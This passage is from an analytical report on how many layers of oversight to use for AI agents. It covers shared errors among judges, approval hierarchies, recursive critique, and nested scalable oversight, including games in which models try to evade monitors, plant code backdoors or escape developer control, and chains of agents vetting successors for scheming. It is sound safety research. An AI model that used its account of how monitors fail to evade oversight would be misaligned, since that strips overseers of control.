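### When judges make the same mistake

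The benefits of voting and of listening to many chains depend on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Von Neumann assumed independence for simplicity and wrote that letting malfunctions depend on one another would be much more realistic. Without this assumption, he could guarantee only that the error after a vote was at most ε + 3q, which is worse than the q of a single reader.

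Voting removes fewer errors when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose readers are still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those errors come from transcripts that mislead every reader. At ε = 0.05, one vote among three reduces the error to 16.8%, a second round to 15.4%, and further rounds to no less than 14.7%. With independent errors, the limit was 5.9%. More levels cannot help with the misleading transcripts, because nearly all the votes on them are wrong. AI judges share errors, so the figures for independent readers are best cases.

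*How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) proves that repeated majority votes can recover the original signal more than half the time even when an adversary controls entire subtrees, if the flip probability is low enough. A compromised group of overseers is therefore less dangerous to a vote than a blind spot shared by every group.

Overseers can also lose their independence by listening to their superiors. *Assessing performance tradeoffs in hierarchical organizations using a diffusive coupling model* (Zino, Ye and Anderson, 2026) models a hierarchy whose members keep adjusting their views towards those they hear, giving weight α to views from the rank above and β to views from the rank below. A larger α always brings a two-layer hierarchy to agreement faster, but the initial view of an ordinary member at the bottom counts for only β/α as much as that of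 an ordinary member at the top.

The same weights affect how quickly a signal travels upwards. In Zino and colleagues' formula for a weak signal entering at the bottom, with three ordinary members and a leader in each unit and β = 1, raising α from 1 to 5 slows the organisation's response by 60%. For stronger signals, the fastest response came at intermediate weights. They proved their results for two layers and found a similar pattern numerically for three. Their model contains no errors of judgement, so it cannot be used to assess how accurate the final agreement is. But a company that relies on votes to correct mistakes has good reason to collect each overseer's verdict before that overseer learns what their superiors think.

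## Levels that approve, veto or correct

Voting trees collect several verdicts before anyone acts on them. A company can instead let each level stop an item. Suppose its agents propose software changes, each of which goes live only after overseers at several levels approve it. An extra level may catch a bad change that everyone below let through, but it may also block a good one.

### One veto or one approval

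*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) argues that the arrangement of decision makers in an organisation affects both the errors they make and how those errors add up. It compares hierarchies with polyarchies. In a hierarchy, an item moves up only if the level below approves it, and the organisation accepts it only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and an item that one overseer rejects goes to another.

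Let g be the probability that an overseer approves a good item and h the probability that the overseer approves a bad one. If errors are independent, a hierarchy of n levels accepts a good item with probability gⁿ and a bad one with probability hⁿ. A polyarchy accepts a good item with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ and a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. With g = 0.95, h = 0.3 and two overseers, the hierarchy accepts 90% of good items and 9% of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts over 99% of good items and 51% of bad ones.

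When two overseers disagree about an item, a polyarchy accepts it and a hierarchy rejects it. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) showed that a polyarchy is better if these disputed items are worth accepting on average. Suppose nine in ten proposed changes are good, a good change adds 1 unit of value and a bad one removes 50. The overseers disagree about 9.5% of good changes and 42% of bad ones. Accepting all the disputed changes would add about 0.09 units per proposed change and remove 2.1, so the company should use a hierarchy. A polyarchy would be better only if a bad change removed less than about 2 units.

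An oversight system can be a polyarchy without looking like one. In the company with a thousand agents, a warning reaches the manager only if every overseer on the way passes it on, so any one of them can clear the agent. If four levels each judged the case afresh with the error rates above, and all four had to object to stop a change, they would stop only 24% of bad changes. If all four had to approve a change before it went ahead, they would stop 99%. A developer therefore has to decide whether an overseer's silence means "stop" or "go ahead" before deciding how many levels to add.

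### The best number of approvals

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many levels a hierarchy should have. Let A be the value per proposed item if the organisation accepted every good item, and B the damage if it accepted every bad one. In the example, A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and B is 0.1 × 50 = 5. If checks cost nothing, a hierarchy of n levels is worth

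$$V(n) = A\,g^n - B\,h^n$$

Another level is worth adding if the damage it prevents exceeds the value it destroys:

$$B\,h^n(1-h) > A\,g^n(1-g)$$

Both sides shrink as levels are added, but the left side shrinks faster because h is below g. Each new level finds fewer bad items left to stop and still rejects the same share of good ones. The value therefore has a single peak, at

$$n^* = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{B}{A}\cdot\dfrac{\ln h}{\ln g}\right)}{\ln(g/h)}$$

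This gives 4.2 in the example, so the best whole number of levels is four.

| Levels | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Value per proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 30.0% | −0.645 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 9.0% | 0.362 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 2.7% | 0.637 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.693 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 0.2% | 0.684 |
| 6 | 73.5% | 0.07% | 0.658 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 0.0006% | 0.539 |

Too few levels do far more harm here than too many. With one level, the company would do better to reject every change, whereas a fifth level reduces the value by about 1%.

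The best depth also rises slowly with the stakes. If a bad change did ten times as much damage, the company would need two more levels. Sah and Stiglitz proved that a hierarchy needs fewer levels when more of the items are good or when checks cost more. In the example, reducing the share of bad changes from 10% to 1% lowers the best depth from four levels to two. A company whose agents have improved therefore probably doesn't need all its old levels of approval, unless the remaining bad changes have become more damaging.

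A hierarchy carries out fewer checks per proposed change than it has levels, because a change rejected at one level never reaches the overseers above. Four levels carry out about 3.5 checks per proposed change. If each check uses resources worth a tenth as much as a good change, the best number of levels falls to three.

The hand-overs in this model are perfect, and the loss comes from the 5% of good changes that each level wrongly rejects. To include losses in the hand-overs, let f be the share of approvals that survive each one, and suppose that a change never goes live if its approval is lost. The best number of levels is still four at f = 0.95 but falls to three at f = 0.9.

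The peak exists because a single veto is final. If six overseers check every change and five approvals are enough, the value rises to 0.816, compared with 0.693 for the best hierarchy. Allowing appeals also helps. With two separate five-level hierarchies, where the second reconsiders whatever the first rejects, the value is 0.830, with only about 5.3 checks per change. Sah and Stiglitz showed that an organisation can come as close as it likes to perfect decisions by combining hierarchies and polyarchies over enough levels. A finite number of levels is best because costs rise quickly with the number of levels while the benefits diminish.

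These results assume that overseers' error rates stay the same when the organisation changes around them. Sah and Stiglitz found conditions under which this is reasonable, but they left out overseers who approve everything without looking, arguing that an organisation would do better to remove them. An overseer who expects three more levels of checks may well become less careful. The results also assume that errors are independent, an assumption that matters even more.

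### When a bad item fools every level

Suppose that some bad changes fool every overseer, perhaps because all the overseers are copies of one model. Let this share of the bad changes be c. To make the comparison fair, keep the overall chance that one overseer approves a bad change at 30%, so that the overseers are no worse individually than before. The value is then

$$V(n) = A\,g^n - B\left[c + (1-c)\left(\frac{0.3-c}{1-c}\right)^{n}\right]$$

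The table is a calculation made here, not one of Sah and Stiglitz's results.

| Bad changes that fool every level | Best number of levels | Value at that depth | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.693 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 4 | 0.600 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 4 | 0.460 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.222 | 11.0% |
| 15% | 3 | −0.002 | 15.5% |

If 10% of bad changes fool every level, the company loses two thirds of the attainable value, but the best depth falls only from four levels to three, and four would be almost as good. The best depth changes little because the shared error takes away a fixed amount of value at every depth. At 15%, the company should reject every change. As in the voting trees, more votes can't recover the value lost to shared error, and neither can appeals.

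Testing one overseer at a time would not reveal errors that overseers share. In every row of the table, a single overseer tested on known bad changes approves 30% of them. Two overseers judging the same bad changes would both approve 9% of them if their errors were independent, and 14% if a tenth of the changes fooled everyone. The share of bad changes that get past both overseers is therefore more informative here than either overseer's own error rate.

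### Critiques of critiques

An overseer can critique work as well as approve or reject it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether the same holds for a critique of a critique, and so on. If so, people could oversee work they cannot judge directly.

In the experiments, a first-round critic reads a question and two answers with reasons, then gives their own answer. A second-round critic reads the same material plus two first-round critiques. Every critic sees the question and everything written at lower levels, so none has to rely on a summary passed up from the level below.

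The first experiment used 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. In further experiments, the same people judged answers and critiques by two versions of the model Qwen2.5, on questions that the model answered better than they did. Finally, models judged their own answers and critiques. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged where there were several settings.

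| Who judges whose work | No critique | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People judging people, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People judging Qwen2.5, four settings | 39.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B judging itself, three tests | 22.4 | 30.2 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B judging itself, three tests | 26.5 | 32.7 | 32.1 | 32.9 |

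(In the third row, "no critique" means that people answered the questions themselves.)

People judging other people improved with every round, and they usually took less time over later rounds. Part of the improvement comes from having more people work on each question, so Wen and colleagues compared each round with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. The later rounds beat the best such vote by at most four percentage points, or two or three of the 64 questions in each test. This is weak evidence that critiques of critiques are better than votes.

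When people judged the AI, results were worse in the third round than in the second in three of the four settings. In the fourth setting, they dropped in the second round and recovered in the third. On average, nearly all the benefit came from the first round. Even so, people were more accurate than the AI output they had just reviewed in 10 of 12 comparisons, which is encouraging for oversight of a stronger system.

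That advantage may not last. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the original success came from people answering the questions they already knew and otherwise deferring to the model. If the same thing happened in the Qwen2.5 experiments, the benefit of a human level will shrink as models come to know more of what people know.

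The models judging themselves did not reliably improve after the first round. Even the first-round gain may be exaggerated, because these figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time, and some of those low scores would have been due to bad luck. Over all questions, most of the models Wen and colleagues tested struggled to improve on their first answers.

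When one of the two inputs was right and the other wrong, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 52–56% of the time in each round. These split decisions give a second check its value in Sah and Stiglitz's model, but here the critic did little better than choosing between the inputs at random. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen2.5 recovered the right answer less than 2% of the time. Gemma 2 did so 13.6% of the time in the first round, 4.8% in the second and 2.7% in the third.

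This is what one would expect if copies of a model make the same mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they do. The questions were hard for the model, and a critic with different weaknesses might also have failed. Both models are small and date from 2024, and stronger critics may do better. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement between levels as confirmation, because by the third round, two wrong critiques that agreed were almost certain to produce another wrong answer.

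### Corrections that introduce new errors

A level that can rewrite an answer may replace one error with another. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured how often this happens when models revise answers to mathematics and science questions. Either a single model reviewed its own answer, or three copies of a model debated for five rounds. The five models tested ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

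The experimenters counted an error as "detected" whenever a model changed the answer it had received. In the debates, models did this between 1% and 21% of the time, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Most of the new answers were wrong in all 14 combinations of model, test and method that they analysed. The share of wrong answers ranged from 53% for Gemini on graduate-level science questions to 94% for Llama on school mathematics.

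A level raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils. It can do this even when most of its changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Nilayam and colleagues are therefore mistaken to conclude that more agents or rounds cannot improve accuracy unless the share of changed answers that are wrong falls. On competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet debate raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 45.2%. Most of that gain came in the first round of debate, and Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting among the three copies explains it.

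A short calculation shows what this means for depth. Let q be the share of answers that are right when they reach a level. The level repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability d. The share that is right afterwards is

$$q' = q(1-d) + (1-q)\,r$$

If every level has the same probability r of correcting a wrong answer and the same probability d of spoiling a right one, repeated corrections move accuracy towards r/(r + d). When accuracy starts below that value, each level improves it by less than the level before. When it starts above, even the first level makes it worse, so the best number of correcting levels is zero.

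GPT-4.1 was above its plateau when it reviewed its own answers to the science questions. It changed about 22% of them and got 34% of the changed ones right, so it corrected 7.4% of all answers. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so it must have replaced right answers with wrong ones on about 9.4% of the questions. These figures imply r = 0.22, d = 0.14 and a plateau of 61%. At the same rates, another review would have lowered accuracy to about 63%.

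They also conflict with the paper's statement that fewer than 2% of changes affected an answer that had been right. The drop in accuracy implies that more than 40% did in this case. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read may explain some of the difference, but they made up less than 6% of the total, too few to explain all of it.

The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were tested on solving problems rather than looking for misconduct, so the rates themselves may not carry over to current AI overseers. A developer can measure r and d for any proposed level by giving it both right and wrong reports, since wrong reports alone would show only the repairs.

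### Corrected work hides weak levels

A level that corrects well creates a different problem, since it makes the level below look better than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. The masking index is the success rate after correction divided by the success rate before it:

$$M = \frac{\sigma_{\text{corr}}}{\sigma_{\text{raw}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma_{\text{raw}} + (1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c$$

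Here c is the share of errors that the corrector catches and repairs. In Azevedo's example, an agent has a raw score of 0.667 and the corrector repairs 70% of its errors, which raises the score to 0.90. The index is therefore 1.35, so the agent appears 35% more competent than it is.

Some of this gap comes from how Azevedo scores the agent. The agent's actual skill is 80%, but its raw score is only 0.667 because Azevedo counts outdated evidence as no evidence of competence. Using 80% directly gives an index of 1.18.

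Masking becomes stronger in a chain where each layer works on the previous layer's corrected output. Azevedo describes a five-layer pipeline whose index rises from 1.35 in the first layer to about 2.3 in the last, and multiplies the five indices to get a total of 14.3. If the index stayed at 1.35, the total would be only 4.5. The index rises this steeply because the layers also get weaker or harder to run. With five layers identical to the first, his formula for a chain gives a total of 6.6.

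In a chain, a total like this equals the success rate with correctors divided by the success rate of the same chain without them. The five identical layers deliver good work 88% of the time, but would do so only 13% of the time if nobody corrected them. With weaker agents, the total in one of Azevedo's simulations reached 38.7, from success rates of roughly 77% with correctors and 2% without. A manager who saw only the final output could easily conclude that the correctors were no longer necessary.

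In another simulation, a policy based only on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction at every hand-over. He acknowledges that his tests are simulations that share the theory's assumptions, with a fixed catch rate and agents that never adapt to the corrector. They show that the formulas are consistent with the simulated system, but they don't measure how large masking is in real systems.

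The same effect can hide a useless level in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. After three levels of approval in the earlier example, only about 0.35% of the remaining changes are bad, so a fourth overseer who approved everything without reading it would be right about 99.65% of the time. The company would have to add known bad changes to that overseer's queue to find out whether the fourth level was catching any.

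## Overseeing stronger models in steps

Nested scalable oversight splits a large gap in ability into smaller ones. Each overseer vets a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next overseer, until the chain reaches the target model. This differs from Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, where every level checks the same proposed change. Engels and colleagues derive the best number of steps for a nested chain. Wen and colleagues had left open how many rounds of critique are best in their own method.

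A chain of n steps has n overseers, so n is again the number of levels. Trust passes from the weakest model to stronger ones, whereas in the hierarchies so far, reports travel up to a manager. If one step fails, an untrustworthy model becomes the next overseer, and Engels and colleagues count the whole chain as a failure.

### Ratings for overseers and the models they oversee

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade oversight. They measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and the overseen model has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

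$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when both sides have equal ratings, a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower, and a 1% chance when it is rated 800 points lower.

Each model has three ratings. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. The other two measure how well it plays one oversight game, one as the overseer and the other as the overseen model. Engels and colleagues had models play each other in every pairing and chose the values of these two ratings that best fitted the results.

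They then assumed a simple link between general rating g and task rating E:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below a general rating of g₁, a model is too weak to play the game, so small improvements don't help. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general rating adds α points of task rating. Above g₂, there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues tested this pattern on a counting game in which players add between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 first wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings showed all three phases, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

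A single step is best on the flat parts of the curve, where intermediate levels don't help. If the first overseer is already as good at the game as any model can be, a stronger overseer would do no better against the target. And if weaker models are just as hard to oversee as the target, the first overseer gains nothing by starting with one of them.

### The best number of steps

Let Δg be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the target. Let Δd be the task gap, which is the target's rating as an overseen model minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. The chain divides Δg into n equal steps. Set the first overseer's task rating to zero, and let m_G and m_H be the slopes for overseers and overseen models. In game j, counting from 0, the two ratings are

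$$G_j = \frac{j\,m_G\,\Delta_g}{n}, \qquad H_j = \Delta_d - m_H\Delta_g + \frac{(j+1)\,m_H\,\Delta_g}{n}$$

The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every game, so its probability of success is the product of the n separate probabilities. If both slopes are 1, the rating difference is the same in every game and the product becomes

$$P(n) = \left(1+10^{(\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

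Suppose the general gap is 1,600 points and the task gap is 800. With one step, the overseer is 800 points behind and wins 1% of the time. With two steps, each game is even, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time (½ × ½). With four steps, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, so the chain succeeds 68% of the time.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
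| Success in each step | 1.0% | 50.0% | 82.3% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 95.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Success of the whole chain | 1.0% | 25.0% | 55.7% | 68.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 78.1% | 77.4% | 73.0% |

In this example, the chance of success is highest with nine steps, although five steps come within five percentage points of that chance. Beyond nine, adding steps lowers the chance of success because making the steps smaller cannot remove all the risk. An overseer facing a model of equal general ability has an 800-point advantage and still loses 1% of the time. Each step carries at least that risk, so a long enough chain almost always fails.

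Engels and colleagues could not solve for the best number exactly, but they found it in three special cases with both slopes equal to 1. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches

$$n^* = \frac{\Delta_g \ln 10}{400}$$

This result comes from balancing two effects. If each step fails with a small probability q, a chain of n steps fails with a probability of about nq. Adding a step creates one more chance to fail but makes every step safer by narrowing the gap each one covers. These effects cancel when each step covers 400/ln 10, or about 174, points of general rating. The formula gives 8.6 steps for a gap of 1,500 points and 9.2 for a gap of 1,600.

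The same formula implies that at the best depth, n*, each overseer fails about 2.7 times as often as it would against an equally capable model. If an overseer loses to an equal with probability ε, the chain's total risk of failure is about 2.7 × n* × ε. To cover 1,600 points with 99.9% reliability, overseers would have to lose to their equals no more than about once in 25,000 games.

The other two special cases both give n* = 1. One is an even game, where Δd equals Δg and equally capable opponents each win half the time. The other is the limit in which the game overwhelmingly favours the overseen model. Engels and colleagues also found numerically that one step seemed best everywhere between these two cases. Their proof for the even game covers this whole range, because the inequality it relies on becomes stronger when the overseen model has an advantage. If an overseer loses to equally capable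 opponents at least half the time, taking smaller steps cannot improve its odds in each game enough to make up for having to win more games.

Surprisingly, the formula implies that if the task gap stays at 800 points, shrinking the general gap from 1,600 to 800 lowers the best chance of success from 78% to 1%. When the general gap is 1,600, the intermediate models are much easier to oversee than the target, so the chain can work up through them, whereas at 800 even a model no more capable than the first overseer wins half its games.

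### When a judgement is lost between steps

In this model, an overseer who wins always gets the right result. But a person or training process must act on the overseer's judgement before the next model can take over, and the judgement may arrive garbled. Let f be the share of judgements that arrive intact. Assume that a garbled judgement makes the step fail, and that garbling is equally likely whatever the judgement was. The chain then succeeds with probability f^n × P(n). The table applies this formula to the same example, using illustrative loss rates. The results are this report's calculations, not the paper's.

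| Loss per step | Best number of steps | Success at that number | Success with nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 2% | 6 | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| 5% | 5 | 57.0% | 49.2% |
| 10% | 4 | 44.8% | 30.3% |
| 20% | 3 | 28.5% | 10.5% |

(The last overseer's judgement counts as a hand-over too. Counting only the n − 1 links between overseers would divide every success rate by f and leave the best numbers unchanged.)

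A loss of only 2% removes a third of the steps because the unavoidable risk per step was just 1% to begin with. When both risks are small, the best depth depends on the ratio between the loss per step, 1 − f, and ε. It is roughly

$$n^* = \frac{\Delta_g \ln 10}{400\,x}, \qquad \text{where } e^x(x-1) = \frac{1-f}{\varepsilon}$$

With no loss, x is 1 and the formula is the one Engels and colleagues derived. If the loss is twice ε, x is about 1.46, so each step should cover 254 points instead of 174. For a given ratio of loss to ε, doubling the general gap still doubles the best number of steps, so garbled judgements don't limit the number of steps to a fixed maximum.

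They do reverse what happens when overseers get better at the game. In the next table, the general gap stays at 1,600 points while the task gets progressively easier for the overseer.

| Task gap | Overseer's chance against an equal | Best steps, no loss | Success | Best steps, 2% loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 90.9% | 8 | 11.1% | 7 | 9.4% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 9 | 78.1% | 6 | 67.5% |
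| 400 | 99.9% | 9 | 97.5% | 4 | 88.6% |
| 0 | 99.99% | 9 | 99.7% | 2 | 94.1% |
| −800 | 99.9999% | 9 | over 99.99% | 1 | 97.0% |

Without loss, the best number of steps stays at nine however large the overseer's advantage becomes. With a 2% loss at each hand-over, the best number falls to one as the advantage grows, because a single step already works nearly every time and each extra hand-over does more harm than good. The formula n* = Δg ln 10/400 therefore holds only for perfect hand-overs. With any fixed loss, one step is best once the overseer's advantage is large enough.

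The assumption that every garbled judgement is fatal is pessimistic. The chain fails if "do not trust this model" turns into "trust it", but if the opposite happens, the developer wrongly rejects a good model and can test it again. A developer who can tell that a judgement is garbled can also ask for it again, so only unnoticed errors that turn distrust into trust need to count towards 1 − f.

### What four oversight games suggest

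Engels and colleagues tested 14 language models in four games to estimate real slopes. In Mafia, five players try to identify a sixth secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge hears two models defend opposite answers and decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer reviews a program that may contain a hidden flaw. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape its developer's control, and another plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

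More capable models were better overseers in all four games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code. Their skill at evading oversight hardly changed in Debate and Wargames, and in Mafia it rose more slowly than their skill at overseeing. In these three games, the best number of steps increased with the general gap.

In Backdoor Code, by contrast, overseen models improved faster than overseers. Overseers start with an advantage but lose it as both sides get stronger, so two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps. This difference may not last, however. Stronger models produced more working flaws, but overseers were no worse at detecting these than at detecting the working flaws of weaker models. Once models nearly always produce a working flaw, they will have little room left to improve in this way.

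Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate success with the best number of steps. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins. In a plain-language summary of the paper, they add that success falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

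Even the 400-point estimates go beyond the data. The general ratings of the models tested ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates assume that the straight lines continue outside that range without flattening. The 1,600-point gap in the worked example is nearly six times as wide. The tests mostly took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Lines fitted to those models don't establish the slopes for current models, which are far more capable.

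Engels and colleagues acknowledge two further limits that bear on how many levels to use. First, they tested single steps, never a whole chain, and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent. Dependence could make the true success rate higher or lower. If some target systems are easy to oversee at every step and others are hard at every step, successes will cluster, and whole chains will succeed more often than the product implies. But if an overseer inherits a blind spot from the model that vetted it, later steps will be weaker than the single-step tests suggest. Second, they told models to behave deceptively instead of training them to do so, and a model role-playing an escape may behave differently from one that is really trying to escape.

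Success in one chain is also not enough if developers have to repeat the process for each new system. Engels and colleagues propose measuring this with a half-life for control. If each chain fails with probability p and developers run one every τ months, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50% is

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln \tfrac12}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With the nine-step chain in the example, p is 22% and the half-life is about 2.8 rounds. For comparison, the paper cites an American aviation standard of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. Choosing the best number of steps gets the most safety out of a given oversight game, but it can't make a poor game safe.

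### One generation vouching for the next

In these games, the researchers always know who won, but a developer relying on a real chain would not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether AI systems are safe. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to assess whether Agent N+1 is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the team that assesses Agent N+2. As in nested oversight, the hope is that if each new agent is only slightly more capable than the previous one, the previous one can handle the work needed to align it.

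Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this chain could fail even if the first agent is trustworthy and no agent sabotages the research. Developers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the new agent. People often make systematic errors in these judgements, so training agents on human approval favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents that share training data and weights may also share errors.

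In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such mistakes, but here a mistaken assessment could put a dangerous agent into use first. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from a case where the developers know they have failed to find a way to align Agent N+1 and can stop. In the formula, therefore, a failed step breaks the chain only if nobody notices the failure. They give reasons to expect unnoticed failures but don't estimate how common they would be.

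They also point out that if Agent N+1 will help to assess Agent N+2, a step must establish both that Agent N+1 is trustworthy and that people can evaluate its research well enough to rely on it. An honest AI could still do research whose errors nobody can find. Engels and colleagues' model leaves out this second requirement, since every AI that passes oversight in it becomes an overseer with the skill its rating predicts. A fixed chance that a trustworthy AI proves unusable as an overseer would reduce each step's chance of success by a constant factor, as f does, and make shorter chains better.

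### Teaching a strong model through weaker ones

Researchers have tested chains of models in a related setting, where a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. A chain adds models of intermediate size, each of which learns from the previous one and teaches the next. These experiments measure accuracy on ordinary tasks, and no model in them tries to evade oversight, but they can still show whether several small steps work better than one large one.

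Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family. They measured how much of the gap a student closed between its teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. On chess puzzles, students closed more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, and almost none with the smallest teachers. Passing the labels through two intermediate models improved the results, especially for the largest students. The chain brought only small gains on language tasks in preliminary tests, and none on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that this simple kind of chain would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

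They explained the difference by noting that students on the other tasks closed at least as large a share of a wide gap as of a narrow one, which leaves less for a chain to improve. But this explanation may be incomplete, because even a constant share should favour a chain. Suppose a teacher is right 40% of the time, and correct labels would bring an intermediate model to 60% and a strong one to 80%. If training always closes half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy correct labels would give, direct teaching brings the strong model to 60%. With a chain, the intermediate model reaches 50% and the strong one 65%. If a chain brings no such gain, the intermediate model may be a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests.

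*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* provides evidence for that. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different form of teaching, in which the student writes its own answers to mathematics problems and the teacher scores them word by word. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to be good at mathematics, then passed its skill to models of up to 14 billion parameters, either directly or through chains of intermediate sizes. All eight chains did slightly worse than direct teaching, and longer chains tended to do slightly worse than shorter ones.

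In a comparison where only the teacher differed, a 3-billion-parameter student learned less from the more accurate teacher. The less accurate teacher was the original 0.5-billion-parameter expert, which solved 39.8% of the test problems. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from that expert and solved 53.0%. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may narrow the set of features that the next model inherits, but they did not test this. If they are right, each link loses information in a way that a developer could not detect by checking the intermediate model's accuracy.

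An earlier study, *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), also found losses in a chain that ran from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The intermediate step partly protected the final model from picking up the weak teacher's errors, but the final model's accuracy generally still degraded too much.

The most favourable recent result comes from *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), which again used chess puzzles, with a chain of models running from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one version, each student trained on a random selection of its teacher's labels. In the other, a small neural network used the teacher's internal activity to estimate which labels were right, and the student trained only on those rated most reliable. The table compares the accuracy of the final students in both studies.

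| Study and method | Size of final student | Direct teaching | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, unfiltered labels | 14 billion | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, filtered labels | 14 billion | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Bao and colleagues, standard method | 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Bao and colleagues, standard method | 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| Bao and colleagues, standard method | 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |
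| Bao and colleagues, variant method | 14 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% |

(The variant rewards the student for following the changes that training made to the teacher, instead of for matching the teacher itself.)

Most of these differences are about one percentage point, so the unfiltered chains give little reason to prefer either design. The contrast between the studies still fits the theory that intermediate steps help when a wide gap causes large losses. Bao and colleagues found that their form of teaching works well even when the student is 28 times the size of the teacher. When they had students copy the teacher's answers instead, students lost 28 percentage points at the largest gap and less than one when they were the same size as their teacher. A chain would have much more loss to repair with copying, which is closer to the chess experiments, but they did not test one there.

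Filtering made a larger difference. The chain's advantage over direct teaching grew from 1.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter student to 2.1 for the next size and 4.1 for the largest. The final student even outperformed one trained on the same number of correct labels, which reached 40%. Part of the reason is that the filter kept some moves that the puzzle database marked wrong but a chess engine rated as strong. The selection of examples mattered more, because replacing those moves with the official answers lowered the student's performance only slightly.

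The filtered chain also received new evidence, which a chain of relays lacks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on puzzles with known solutions, so correct answers from outside the chain partly determined which labels each student saw. On single steps in other subjects, a filter trained on one set of questions also worked on another set in the same format, but filters did worse when the format changed. To oversee models beyond human ability with this method, a developer would need tasks that resemble the target's work and whose answers people can still work out themselves.

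## What language models lose when they relay a message

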